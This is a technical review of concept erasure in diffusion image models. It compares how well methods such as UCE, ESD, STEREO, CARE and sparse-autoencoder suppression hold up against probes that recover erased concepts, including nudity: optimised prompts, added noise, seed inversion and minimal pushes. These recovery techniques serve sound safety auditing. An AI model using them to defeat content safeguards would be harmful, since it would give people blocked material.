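None of these probes trains the weights further or searches for a special seed. The published version of the study, which covers more than 100,000 images, adds a probe that uses a classifier on the unfinished picture to push each step toward the concept. Lu and colleagues report that this brought back traces of concepts even in models that had withstood other probes.

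The team then used an image classifier to check whether the concept was in the picture. The accuracy figures cover only the ten objects; for styles, they used CLIP scores. To measure retention, they prompted each model for the 12 concepts that had not been erased from it.

### How often the concepts came back

The table gives the percentage of images in which the classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives the equivalent percentage for concepts that should have survived, where higher is better. "Early" and "later" refer to how far the original model had got in generating the image before the erased model took over.

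| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimised text vector | Optimised words | Unfinished picture, early | Unfinished picture, later | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
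| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

With ordinary prompts, all seven methods appear to work about equally well. The differences are much larger when the methods are tested with an optimised text vector. In this test, the concept appears in 71.2% of images from the model edited with UCE. This is close to full recovery, because the classifier recognises the object in 78% of the unedited model's images.

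These results fit the way the methods work. UCE and ESD-x change only the layers that take in the prompt, and for both, a different text vector restores most of what the concept's name used to produce. ESD-u changes the other layers, and recovery is half as frequent. RECE does well against optimised words (7.2%) but badly against optimised vectors (58.2%). It blocks some of the vectors that UCE missed, perhaps including most of those that words can produce, but words can produce only a small fraction of all possible vectors.

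Some of the ESD figures may be too pessimistic, because Lu and colleagues trained it for 200 steps rather than the original 1,000, though each step was twice as large. Longer training might have made the erasure hold up better, but it might also have done more damage.

A low figure doesn't prove that a concept has been erased, because the search may have missed inputs that bring it back. After erasure by gradient ascent, the concept appeared in 0.6% of images with an optimised vector but in 6.5% with optimised words, even though a search over vectors has more freedom at each position in the prompt. The two searches evidently explore different inputs, and neither is exhaustive. In one example, adding noise brought back a church where both searches had failed with the same prompt and seed.

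Earlier work had already brought back erased concepts by searching for inputs, as in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), or by combining concepts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) also found that optimised prompts bring back erased concepts more often than ordinary prompts do. They raised the share of images with the erased concept from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% for UCE. ESD therefore did worse than UCE, whereas both versions of ESD did slightly better than UCE in the same kind of test by Lu and colleagues. The share stayed at about 15% for a third method, Receler, which includes training to resist such prompts during erasure.

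### Noise and unfinished pictures

The noise probe uses the ordinary prompt, without searching for an input. It still brought the concept back in more than a fifth of images for UCE and both versions of ESD. For ESD-u, it worked almost as well as an optimised text vector.

Part of the effect comes from selection, because the team generated many pictures for each prompt and kept the one that CLIP rated closest to the concept. A model that produces a garbage truck only occasionally would still get a high score. But selection only helps if some of the pictures show the concept. The team also tried two standard versions of the denoising procedure that add a normal amount of fresh noise. These gave about 13% for ESD-u, 20% for ESD-x and 17 to 18% for UCE, while the fully deterministic procedure almost never produced the concept. For UCE, the unusual amount of noise added only a few points. A developer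 who tests an erased model only with the deterministic procedure may see the concept much less often than users of the same model will.

Lu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why noise helps. Without noise, the process follows a single path from each seed, and the erasure has turned that path away from the concept. Adding noise lets the process reach nearby states too. If the model's predictions in some of those states still contain a weak signal of the concept, the process may reach them and later steps may strengthen the signal. The argument assumes that the signal exists and doesn't estimate how likely this is to happen, so the probe has to test whether the signal is there and how often the process recovers it.

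Results from the unfinished pictures are harder to interpret, because the original model has already put some of the concept into them. As Kwon and colleagues found for h-space edits, the early steps largely determine what a picture contains. A model that had never seen a French horn might still sharpen a blurred one into something that a classifier accepts. The study compares the erased models only with the unedited one, so nobody knows how a model that never learned the concept would score. The probe is also not a realistic way to get blocked content, since anyone who can run the original model doesn't need the erased one.

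With STEREO, the concept appeared in only 3.2% of images when the unedited model handed over early, but in 21.2% when it handed over later. The erased model can evidently complete the concept in many images that the unedited model has started. This fits STEREO's training, which collects text inputs that lead to the concept and steers the model away from them, but includes no half-drawn images from the unedited model.

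### The masked picture

The results on masked pictures seem the most alarming. Every erased model scored between 61.7% and 69.1%, compared with 77.7% for the unedited model, and even gradient ascent appears to have removed almost nothing.

But the classifier classified the whole picture, and the mask covered only the centre. It could often recognise an airliner from the wings and tail outside the mask, whatever the model had painted inside it. Its accuracy is therefore a poor measure of erasure.

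The CLIP scores are more useful, because the team calculated them for the masked area alone. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, ESD-x 26.8, RECE 26.3, the task vector 25.9, gradient ascent 24.8, ESD-u 23.9 and STEREO 22.7. By this measure all the methods had some effect, and the surrounding image helped some models more than others. The task-vector model, which had resisted both kinds of optimised input fairly well, filled in a recognisable part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. STEREO and gradient ascent produced little that made sense. Each method's scores vary by about 3 points from case to case, so the order of methods with similar scores means little.

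### What the model draws instead

If a method destroys a concept, the model should settle on one nearby substitute, whereas if it only interferes with guidance, the pictures should vary more. Lu and colleagues checked this by generating pictures at increasing strengths of erasure and tracking their average position in CLIP's embedding space.

As erasure got stronger, gradient ascent and the task vector moved the pictures steadily away from the original concept, often towards a single replacement. With ESD-x and ESD-u, the pictures changed early to a varied set, similar to what the model draws without a prompt, and stronger erasure then made little difference. The CLIP scores for ordinary prompts are consistent with this. After gradient ascent, the classifier almost never recognised the concept, but the pictures still scored 24.3 for its name, the highest of the seven methods, so they seem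 to be close to the concept. STEREO's pictures had the lowest score, 19.6, so its models produce something quite different when prompted with the name, even though the method resists most probes.

The two categories therefore fit the methods at the extremes better than those in the middle. UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u behave like avoidance in nearly every test, and gradient ascent behaves like destruction. RECE is closer to UCE, on which it builds. The task vector and STEREO look like avoidance under some probes and destruction under others. Lu and colleagues accept that the division isn't absolute and that avoidance can sometimes lead to one consistent substitute. In the published version, they conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance.

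### Robustness costs other concepts

The methods that resisted recovery best also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. STEREO reduced recovery through an optimised text vector to 6.3%, but the classifier recognised unrelated concepts in only 52.8% of pictures made after STEREO, compared with 75.0% for UCE. Ranking the seven methods by how well they retain unrelated concepts gives almost the same order as ranking them by how easily an optimised vector brings the erased concept back. Only two pairs swap places, RECE with ESD-x and the task vector with STEREO, and each pair is nearly tied on one of the measures.

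General damage, which makes a model draw everything badly, explains only a small part of gradient ascent's apparent robustness. Gradient ascent retained about 70% as much as UCE did (52.2 against 75.0). If general damage were the only difference between them, an optimised vector would have brought the concept back in about 50% of images after gradient ascent, instead of 0.6%.

The methods also vary a lot in how much retention they lose to gain robustness. ESD-u halved recovery through text vectors compared with ESD-x, and its retention was only one point lower, a difference within the margin of error. The task vector was as robust as STEREO against such vectors and retained almost 8 points more. Lu and colleagues shortened gradient ascent to limit the harm it does, so its place in the table partly reflects that choice. Srivatsan and colleagues say that STEREO largely preserves harmless content,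 but *SuMa* (2025) reports, as Lu and colleagues do, that it loses image quality in gaining robustness.

### Shared directions

The geometry of concept directions suggests why this trade-off exists. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, start from AdaVD, a method that works on the value vectors in cross-attention. AdaVD takes the value vector t of the unwanted concept and removes its direction from every value vector v that resembles it:

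new v = v − [(t · v) / (t · t)] × t

However, t contains more than the concept, just as the glasses vector also contained age. The vector for a celebrity includes features common to all faces, and the vector for a painter includes brushstrokes that other painters use.

Their method, CARE, collects the value vectors of a few concepts to keep, which the authors call anchors, as the rows of a matrix B. It then replaces t with a different direction:

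d = [(1/M) BᵀB + γI]⁻¹ t

where M is the number of anchors and I the identity matrix. The matrix in brackets is large in directions that the anchors use heavily, so its inverse shrinks those parts of t. What remains is mostly the part that distinguishes the target from the anchors. With a very large γ, the anchors stop mattering and d points along t again, as in AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, CARE becomes a strict projection that removes only the part of t perpendicular to all the anchors. Any value vector made up of anchor vectors then stays exactly as it was.

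In this example, a value vector has two numbers, one for faces in general and one for what is particular to Bruce Lee. His vector is (3, 1), because most of a picture of him is just a face. Another actor, the only anchor, has the vector (2, 0). The table shows what each edit does to both vectors.

| Direction removed | Other actor, originally (2, 0) | Bruce Lee, originally (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole target, (3, 1) | (0.20, −0.60) | (0, 0) |
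| CARE with γ = 1 | (1.47, −0.88) | (1.76, −1.06) |
| CARE with γ = 0.2 | (1.96, −0.28) | (2.80, −0.40) |
| Strict projection, (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |

Removing the whole target erases Bruce Lee completely but also removes nine-tenths of the other actor's face. The strict projection leaves the other actor unchanged and turns Bruce Lee into an anonymous face. That is ideal for ordinary prompts, but it leaves most of what the model needs to draw him. In a real model, a concept depends on many such shared parts across many layers, and if an edit spares them all, other inputs may still produce the concept. Removing them blocks more of those inputs but damages every other concept that uses the same parts.

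For the same reason, erasing more concepts does more damage to other pictures. The more directions an edit has to change, the fewer are left that no other concept uses. Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase some of 1,000 artists while preserving the rest. With 100 artists erased, pictures from everyday captions were almost as good as before, with a Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) of 15.1 compared with 14.5 for the original model. With 500 erased, the distance rose to 72.4, and the pictures no longer matched their captions well.

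### Choosing the direction more carefully

In the tests by Upman and colleagues, a better direction often improved both erasure and retention. When they erased Bruce Lee from Stable Diffusion 1.4, the CLIP score for his name fell from 30.8 to 20.7 with AdaVD and to 18.4 with CARE. The Fréchet inception distance between the original and edited pictures of Tom Cruise was 13.1 with AdaVD and 5.9 with CARE. Results for painters were similar. When they erased Van Gogh, only Warhol's pictures came out slightly worse.

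CARE had more trouble separating closely related concepts. When it removed Snoopy and Mickey Mouse together, Mickey's score fell only to 22.6, compared with 19.9 for AdaVD. When the anchors closely resembled Bruce Lee, his score fell to 22.9 instead of 17.2, because the protected directions included some of his own. When γ was set too low, at 0.1, his score stayed at 30.0 and the erasure practically failed.

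The CLIP scores after CARE erased Snoopy don't fit the claim of better retention. SpongeBob's score fell from 27.3 to 22.7 and Mickey's from 26.5 to 23.9, while AdaVD left both unchanged. Upman and colleagues treat these scores as secondary because they judge retention by the inception distance, which improved. But SpongeBob's score fell more than half as much as Snoopy's, which suggests that the edit made SpongeBob harder to recognise.

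CARE also edits values while the model runs and doesn't change the weights, so it counts as an external method under the test of Kumar and colleagues, and a user with the weights can remove it. The CARE paper reports results only for ordinary prompts. They show that a well-chosen direction reduces side effects, but not whether the concept would reappear under the probes of Lu and colleagues.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to the weights in *HOSE*. They criticize UCE for merely weighing erasure against preservation, so that more of one always means less of the other. They allow only changes to the matrices that have almost no effect on the text vectors of the concepts to keep, and they set the limit separately for different layers of the U-Net. They report 80% less harmful content than in the unedited model and better resistance to adversarial prompts than earlier methods,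 though image quality still fell somewhat.

*SuMa* maps the directions of the unwanted concept onto those of a close relative, so that a request for a garbage truck produces a semi-trailer truck. The relative already shares most of the unwanted concept's directions, so less has to change. *AEGIS* (2026) instead changes what the model learns to move away from. According to the paper, ESD's training target leaves parts of the concept untouched, so AEGIS uses an adversarial search to find a point nearer the concept's centre. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) also found that erasure affects more than the unwanted concept, so a developer who erases garbage trucks should check other trucks too.

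## Whether an erased concept still has likely starting noise

Most tests of erasure change the prompt, but a diffusion model's picture also depends on its seed, the noise it starts from. Rusanovsky and colleagues hypothesized that a properly erased model has no likely seed that yields a good picture of the concept. All nine erasure methods they tested failed this standard. But their method starts from a picture that already shows the concept, so it may measure how well the network reproduces pictures in general.

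### Running the process backward

Inversion is possible because anyone who knows the noise the network predicted in a deterministic step can undo that step. In the example from the first section, a step with guided noise (−0.2, 0.9) turned (0.5, 0.6) into (0.76, 0.38). To go backward, the program removes this noise from (0.76, 0.38), which gives the clean estimate (1.1, −0.2). It then mixes the same noise back in at the higher noise level to get (0.5, 0.6).

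The program can't calculate this noise directly, because the network calculated it from (0.5, 0.6), the state that the program is trying to find. The program therefore starts with the network's prediction for (0.76, 0.38). If that prediction were (−0.1, 0.8), the backward step would lead to (0.535, 0.565), which is close to (0.5, 0.6). Running the network on this estimate gives a better prediction, and the program can repeat the correction. Doing this for each step leads from the picture back to a seed.

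Rusanovsky and colleagues then ran the erased model forward from the seed and measured how closely the result matched the original picture, using peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels (dB). At 25 dB, the typical error is about 14 brightness levels out of 255, and at 34 dB it is about 5.

### How likely a seed is

A seed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 consists of k = 16,384 numbers from a standard normal distribution. Its negative log-likelihood is

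NLL = (k/2) ln(2π) + ½ × (sum of the squared numbers)

and a lower value means a more likely seed. The first term is always 15,056. The squares average 1, so the second term averages 8,192. A random seed therefore has an NLL of about 23,248, with a standard deviation of about 91.

The most likely single seed consists only of zeros, but Rusanovsky and colleagues found that it gives a poor picture, because the model practically never meets such seeds in training. They therefore measure how far a group of seeds is from the typical value. They invert pictures of the erased concept and a reference set of ordinary photographs without it, and calculate

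relative distance = distance(concept seeds, random seeds) / distance(reference seeds, random seeds)

Each distance measures how far one distribution of NLL values has to shift to match another. A ratio of 1 means the concept's pictures are about as likely as ordinary photographs. A successful erasure should give a high ratio.

In the paper's illustration, the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) is 23,200 for random seeds, 24,900 for reference seeds and 25,900 for concept seeds. Reference seeds are 1,700 above the random-seed average and concept seeds are 2,700 above it, so concept seeds are 1.6 times as far from typical noise. The paper gives the relative distance as 2.49, which fits the ratio of the squared gaps (about 2.5). For a much better erasure, with concept seeds at 34,400, it gives a relative distance of 43.

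### Nine methods and six concepts

The team tested nudity, Van Gogh's style and four kinds of object, though not every method was available for every concept. The table compares the unedited model with the range across the models that had the concept erased.

| Concept | Match, unedited (dB) | Match, erased (dB) | Relative distance, unedited | Relative distance, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.2 | 34.1–34.3 | 1.37 | 0.54–1.45 |
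| Van Gogh | 27.6 | 27.2–27.6 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |
| Church | 28.7 | 28.7–28.8 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Garbage truck | 29.0 | 28.9–29.0 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.94 |
| Parachute | 32.5 | 32.3–32.5 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Tench | 31.4 | 31.4 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |

Every average match was better than 25 dB. The largest relative distance, for parachutes after ESD, was only 2.49 in the paper's text and 2.43 in its full table. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the methods did not truly erase the concepts.

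They also suggest that a ratio below 1 is a sign that a method removed only the link from the words to the concept. But the unedited model scores 0.52 for the tench, a fish, so the low ratios for the tench must come from the choice of pictures. The unedited model's score is a better baseline than 1, and most erased models score close to it.

### One picture, many seeds

If only one seed led to each picture, a developer might hope to block that seed. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore looked for ten different seeds for each of five pictures per concept. They started from the compressed form of an unrelated photograph, adjusted it until the decoder produced the target picture, and then inverted the result to get a seed. They found ten seeds for every picture and 1,000 for one picture of a garbage truck.

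The reconstructions were worse than before. The average match ranged from 22.8 to 30.3 dB, and the relative distance reached 6.57 for Van Gogh after ESD, compared with 4.89 for the unedited model.

The seeds for the same picture were far apart, with an average cosine distance of 0.61 to 0.80, where 0 means two vectors point the same way and 1 means they are perpendicular. The unedited model gave almost the same distances. Some of the variety probably comes from the decoder, which can turn different compressed grids into nearly the same picture. These erasure methods don't change the decoder. Finding even 1,000 seeds doesn't show how often a random seed would lead to the concept, because they are a negligible share of all possible seeds.

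### Memory or reconstruction

With small enough steps, deterministic denoising links every picture to exactly one starting noise, even if the model never learned to generate what the picture shows. Reconstructing a picture well is therefore weak evidence that the model retains the concept. The argument that the model retains it depends on how likely that starting noise is.

Likelihood is often a poor guide to what a model has learned, although in principle it could reveal an erasure. For example, if a model could draw only faint grey patterns, a bright picture would need a very unlikely seed with enormous numbers in it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) reports that a model trained on one set of images gave higher likelihoods to images from a different set, but this was the likelihood of the whole picture rather than of the seed. *The Signal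 in the Noise* (2026) describes an earlier method that relies on diffusion models mapping even unfamiliar pictures to approximately ordinary noise. The paper's own method uses a different type of generator, which maps unfamiliar pictures to unusual noise.

The NLL also depends only on the seed's length. A seed in which every number is 1 has an NLL of 23,248, exactly the average, although random sampling would never produce it. A seed could therefore contain a faint trace of the picture and still have an ordinary NLL. The ten seeds for each picture do seem to share something, since they were much closer together than random seeds of this size, which are almost exactly perpendicular (a cosine distance within about 0.03 of 1). *M-ErasureBench* also found that inverted seeds often bring erased concepts back, and it states that such seeds inherently preserve information about the concept.

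The seeds are also not always likely in the everyday sense. For nudity after erasure with EraseDiff, the average NLL was about 24,400, roughly 12 standard deviations above that of random seeds. The relative distance was still low because the seeds of ordinary photographs were even further from random seeds, at about 24,900.

Rusanovsky and colleagues ran two controls to check whether inversion can reproduce any image at all. In the first, they cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result in a model with churches erased. The match was only 15 dB, compared with about 26 dB for the intact picture, and the NLL rose from 23,050 to 23,890. In the second, they generated a strange image from an extremely unlikely seed and inverted it. The resulting seed had a fairly ordinary likelihood, but the match was below 20 dB.

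Inversion does fail on some pictures, but a shuffled church differs from a real photograph in much more than its subject, so the control shows only that the network reconstructs natural-looking pictures better than scrambled ones. A model trained without any churches would be a more useful control, but the paper doesn't include one. If such a model reproduced church photographs just as well, from equally likely seeds, the test would not be measuring memory of churches. The paper's comparison with the unedited model can't resolve this either, because the scores would be similar if erasure had removed nothing or if the test couldn't detect what it removed.

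### Testing with ordinary random seeds

A simpler test is to draw seeds at random and count how often the concept appears. This avoids the objection because it doesn't use a picture of the concept or search for a special seed or prompt. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* with 200 prompts for nudity. They generated one picture per prompt with a fixed seed, then 20 more with random seeds.

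The table shows their results next to the relative distances for the same methods. The last column covers only prompts that had passed the test with the fixed seed.

| Model | Relative distance, nudity | Nude images, random seeds | Nude images, prompts that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 1.37 | 85.2% | 70% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 1.34 | 81.1% | 55% |
| UCE | 1.37 | 33.5% | 25% |
| ESD | 1.45 | 12.8% | 7% |
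| SalUn | 1.39 | 2.2% | 1% |

These results support part of the original conclusion: erased models do have likely seeds for nudity, in the sense that random sampling finds them. But relative distance doesn't reflect large differences between the methods. SalUn, which retrains only the weights that most affect the concept, produced nudity about one-fortieth as often as the unedited model, yet the two models have nearly the same relative distance. Rusanovsky and colleagues could reply that their standard covers every way of producing a concept, and that SalUn may only have weakened the response to these prompts. Inversion alone can't show whether this is true.

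Testing each prompt with one fixed seed gives a fair estimate of the overall rate. For ESD, the rate was 14.0% with the fixed seed and 12.8% with random seeds. However, one harmless picture is not enough to establish that a particular prompt is safe.

Komaei Koma and colleagues attribute the problem to training, where most updates use seeds that no longer produce the concept. They use a classifier to score the image from each seed, then weight that seed's update by its score divided by the average score. If four seeds score 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Across 4,000 images, this reduced the number with nudity from 510 to 201 for ESD and from 491 to 60 for another method, ACE.

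*Unlearning at the Starting Line* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on one-step generators, searches for difficult seeds during training instead of relying on random sampling to find them. In tests with 20 seeds per prompt, failures fell by 18% to 90% for all five erasure methods. In tests with one fixed seed, failures rose slightly for two of the five, from 13 to 15 and from 12 to 14 out of 200. A developer who tested only the fixed seed might have rejected an improvement.

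### The smallest push that brings a concept back

Random sampling can miss rare failures, and it doesn't show where in the denoising process they arise. Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, measures how far a program has to push an erased model before it draws the concept. The program leaves the weights alone and adds a push u to the predicted noise at every step. It searches for the pushes with the lowest total cost, or *action*:

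action = ½ × Σ |u|² × (length of the step)

The barrier is the lowest cost that still produces the concept. In theory, it has an exact meaning for models that add fresh noise at every step. The minimum average cost of guaranteeing that the concept appears is −ln P, where P is the probability that the model would draw it without any push. The barrier is then 0.7 for a probability of 50%, 4.6 for 1% and 13.8 for one in a million.

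This deals with the reconstruction objection in two ways. The search tests only whether the concept is present, so it has no target picture to reproduce. It also measures how much force it applies to the model. Enough force might make even a thoroughly erased model draw a church, but the measured force would be high. In inversion, by contrast, information about the picture can enter through the seed, and the NLL may not reflect it.

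This kind of search can find an image that a detector wrongly classifies as showing the concept. Zhu therefore requires that two different image-recognition models, CLIP and DINOv2, both detect it.

Zhu then checked the barriers against ordinary use, by generating 1,500 pictures per model from plain prompts and random seeds and counting the concept with other detectors. The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 with nudity or one of five objects suppressed. These are the results for nudity:

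| Model | Barrier | Nude images |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | about 0 | 88.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | about 0 | 85.5% |
| UCE | 3.9 | 16.4% |
| ESD | 75.5 | 9.8% |
| RECE | 224.5 | 1.4% |

The barriers are in the right order, but they can't be read as probabilities. If they could, a barrier of 75.5 would mean that ESD's model draws nudity less than once in 10³² attempts, but it did so about once in ten. The search finds a set of pushes that works, not necessarily the smallest, and longer searches lowered the barriers by roughly 40% or more. Zhu therefore relies only on the ranking. Even the ranking is more reliable within a concept than between concepts, since UCE's barrier for churches was also about 76, but 86% of the pictures still showed a church.

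Across 18 combinations of concept and method, a higher barrier tended to go with fewer failures (a rank correlation of −0.76). In all 18 of Zhu's comparisons between two methods on the same concept, the method with the higher barrier failed less often. Eleven of these involved Safe Latent Diffusion, which leaves the weights unchanged and is easy to rank, so the other seven are better evidence. The size of the change to the cross-attention weights takes much less compute to measure and ranked the methods almost as well, with 18 of 19 comparisons correct. However, calculating it requires the original weights, and it can't be used to assess methods that leave the weights unchanged.

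The high barriers don't seem to come from general damage to the models, because the ESD models' pictures matched unrelated prompts almost as well as the unedited model's did. But a high barrier doesn't guarantee safety, since some models with high barriers still produced the concept when given optimised text inputs. The audit therefore complements the input-based probes in the previous section.

The pattern also held in a smaller, distilled version of Stable Diffusion, which Zhu tested on churches and parachutes. Rectified-flow models such as Flux would need a different definition of the barrier, because they add no fresh noise during generation.

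### Using the audit to repair a model

The search also finds the path back to the concept that needs the least push. Most of the push comes in the early, noisy steps, which fits the earlier finding that those steps determine what a picture contains. Zhu took the pictures at the ends of such paths, together with failures from ordinary sampling, and found text vectors that represent them. Zhu then used UCE's formula to erase those vectors from the model as well.

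The table shows the share of 1,500 new images that contain the concept. For comparison, Zhu applied the same formula to the concept's name and to random vectors.

| Edit | Nudity, after UCE | Church, after RECE |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 16.2% | 7.1% |
| Erase the name again | 7.1% | 28.5% |
| Erase random vectors | 1.4% | 8.8% |
| Erase vectors from the audit | 0% | 2.1% |

For nudity, even random vectors removed most of the failures, so the audit's advantage is small in absolute terms. It matters more for churches, where the other edits made the results worse, and for golf balls after UCE. In the golf ball case, about 81% of pictures originally showed a golf ball. Random vectors reduced that share to 53.8%, and vectors from the audit reduced it to 4.1%.

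The church repair also changed unrelated pictures considerably, with a Fréchet inception distance of 89 between those made before and after. It missed two of the four targets Zhu had set in advance, one for remaining failures and one for side effects. A gentler version left a church in 2.3% of pictures and reduced the distance to 61. Reducing that share to 0.1% raised the distance to 288.

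## Detecting and removing concepts with sparse features

Erasure methods such as ESD and UCE change many weights at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights which concepts the changes affect. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a developer can check what features respond to before suppressing them, and many of these features match one concept each. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that SAE features usually locate a concept well in an unfinished picture, but suppressing them often damages the picture.

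### Rewriting activations as features

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained SAEs on activations from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They chose cross-attention blocks in the expanding half of the U-Net, where the activations form a 16 × 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. Each position corresponds to a patch of the picture, and the SAE treats every patch separately. For a patch with activations x, it calculates

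z = TopK(W(enc) × (x − b))

x̂ = W(dec) × z + b

The list z has 20,480 entries, one for each feature. TopK keeps the 32 largest and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W(dec) is one feature's direction, so x̂ is a constant b plus 32 of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, plus a second term that keeps features from falling out of use. Because so few features can be active at once, the SAE does best when each one stands for something that recurs in many pictures. About 18% of the variation in the activations is missing from x̂.

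This training uses no labels, so someone still has to find out which features belong to a concept. Cywiński and Deja give every feature a score at each denoising step:

score = mᵢ(concept) / Σ m(concept) − mᵢ(other) / Σ m(other)

where mᵢ is the average activation of feature i on pictures with or without the concept, and each sum covers all features. Suppose an SAE has only three features, with average activations of 6, 3 and 1 on pictures of horses and 0.5, 3.5 and 1 on other pictures. Their shares are 60%, 30% and 10% for horses and 10%, 70% and 20% for the rest, which gives scores of 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. Only the first is a horse feature. The second is strongly active on horses too, but even more so elsewhere.

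High scores were rare. An average of 1.9 features per object was enough for a simple classifier to recognise the object at most denoising steps, and a single feature was enough for a style. When Cywiński and Deja showed GPT-4o the patches that activated the selected rabbit features, it described rabbits' faces and ears. Adding a style's features while the model ran with an empty prompt produced pictures in that style. Cywiński and Deja warn that people could use the method to promote harmful content instead of blocking it.

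### Turning features down

To remove a concept, SAeUron multiplies the activations of its features by a negative number while the model runs:

new zᵢ = γ × mᵢ(concept) × zᵢ

where γ is negative and sets the strength. The rule applies only in patches where the feature is more active than its average, so most of a picture without the concept stays as it was. Afterwards, the program adds back the part of x that the SAE failed to reproduce.

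If a horse feature has an activation of 2 in a patch and averages 0.5 on pictures of horses, setting γ to −5 changes its activation to −5 × 0.5 × 2 = −5. The patch goes from two steps in the horse direction to five steps in the opposite direction. This is a form of steering whose strength depends on how much of the concept is present. Setting the activation to zero would be gentler, but weak suppression often leaves the object in the picture.

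The usual test for these methods is UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 20 objects and 50 artistic styles. It comes with a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 trained on those objects and styles, and classifiers that recognise them. *Unlearning accuracy* is how often the classifier fails to recognise the removed concept in pictures generated from prompts that name it. Two retention scores measure how often the classifier still recognises other concepts, one for concepts of the same kind and one for concepts of the other kind. If an object was removed, for example, the first score covers the other objects and the second covers styles. The main score is the average of all three.

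On this average, SAeUron reached 98.1% for styles but only 82.3% for objects. SalUn did better on objects (94.3%), while UCE (56.1%) and ESD (64.1%) did worse. UCE and ESD removed objects slightly more often than SAeUron but badly damaged everything else.

### One feature for each concept

Objects are harder partly because an unsupervised SAE can spread one concept over several features, a problem called feature splitting. The developer then has to search for the right number of features as well as the right strength. Testing 30 possible feature counts at seven strengths each takes 210 trials per object.

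Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *SAEmnesia*, tried to tie each concept to one feature during training. They start with an ordinary SAE, assign every concept to its highest-scoring feature, and then continue training with labels taken from the prompts. For each labelled concept in a picture, they add the term

−log σ(v)

to the training error, where v is the assigned feature's value before TopK and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The term is 0.69 at v = 0 and 0.13 at v = 2, so training raises the assigned feature whenever its concept is present. Two further terms penalise high activations in general and correlations between object features and style features.

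For flowers, the highest score of any feature rose from 0.017 to 0.040. The average for objects on UnlearnCanvas rose to 91.5%, and each object needed only seven trials. The suppression could also be weaker, with an average γ of −6.6 instead of −21.3. With nine objects removed, unlearning accuracy was 92.4%, compared with 64% for SAeUron. But average retention was only 60.9%, so removing many objects still badly damaged the rest.

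SAEmnesia's supervision did not separate closely related concepts. Cats and dogs shared their most active feature at ten denoising steps, as many as in SAeUron. The correlation penalty separates objects from styles, but not one object from another. The supervision also helped little with unfamiliar concepts. With an SAE trained on half of the styles, unlearning accuracy for the other half was 53%, close to SAeUron's 51%.

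The nudity test comes closest to the content developers want to block. The table shows how many exposed body parts a detector found in images generated from the I2P prompts. The count includes feet, bellies and armpits.

| Method | Features suppressed | Detections |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | none | 743 |
| UCE | does not use features | 182 |
| ESD-u | does not use features | 123 |
| SAeUron | 205 | 18 |
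| SAEmnesia, one feature | 1 | 47 |
| SAEmnesia, two features | 2 | 9 |

SAeUron needed 205 features for nudity but only about two for an object, so its SAE had evidently split nudity into many parts. The supervised version did better with two features than with one. Cassano and colleagues used two because they had labelled nudity with two prompts, one for men and one for women. They suggest nudity is also harder to concentrate in one feature because the training data contained so little of it. By these counts, two well-chosen features suppress nudity better than any weight edit in the comparison, but the counts don't measure how the pictures look.

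### When suppression damages the picture

In a second paper, *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to check the pictures these methods produce for blank areas, blobs that clash with the rest of the picture, and faint silhouettes. The model found such artefacts in 2% of pictures from the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5, in 57% after SAeUron had removed an object, and in 49.8% after SAEmnesia had.

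Even these figures may be too low. On a smaller set of 150 pictures, a majority of 18 human raters saw artefacts in 90.7% of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the automatic judge detected them in 39.5%. For nudity removal with one SAEmnesia feature, the automatic judge detected artefacts in 98% of the pictures. Some of the low nudity counts in the table may therefore come from pictures too damaged to show much. UnlearnCanvas has the same weakness, because it counts an unrecognisable picture as a successful removal.

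A possible cause is that suppression produces activations the later layers have never had to process. In the example of the horse on grass, suppression changes the amount of horse from 2 to −5, a large negative amount that no ordinary picture contains. If the two feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the length of the features' contribution to the patch grows from √(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6 to √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8. At a typical suppression strength, 27.6% of the activation values after SAeUron and 28% after SAEmnesia lay outside the unedited model's range. The unedited model's activation vectors had lengths of around 100, while some of the altered ones reached 1,000.

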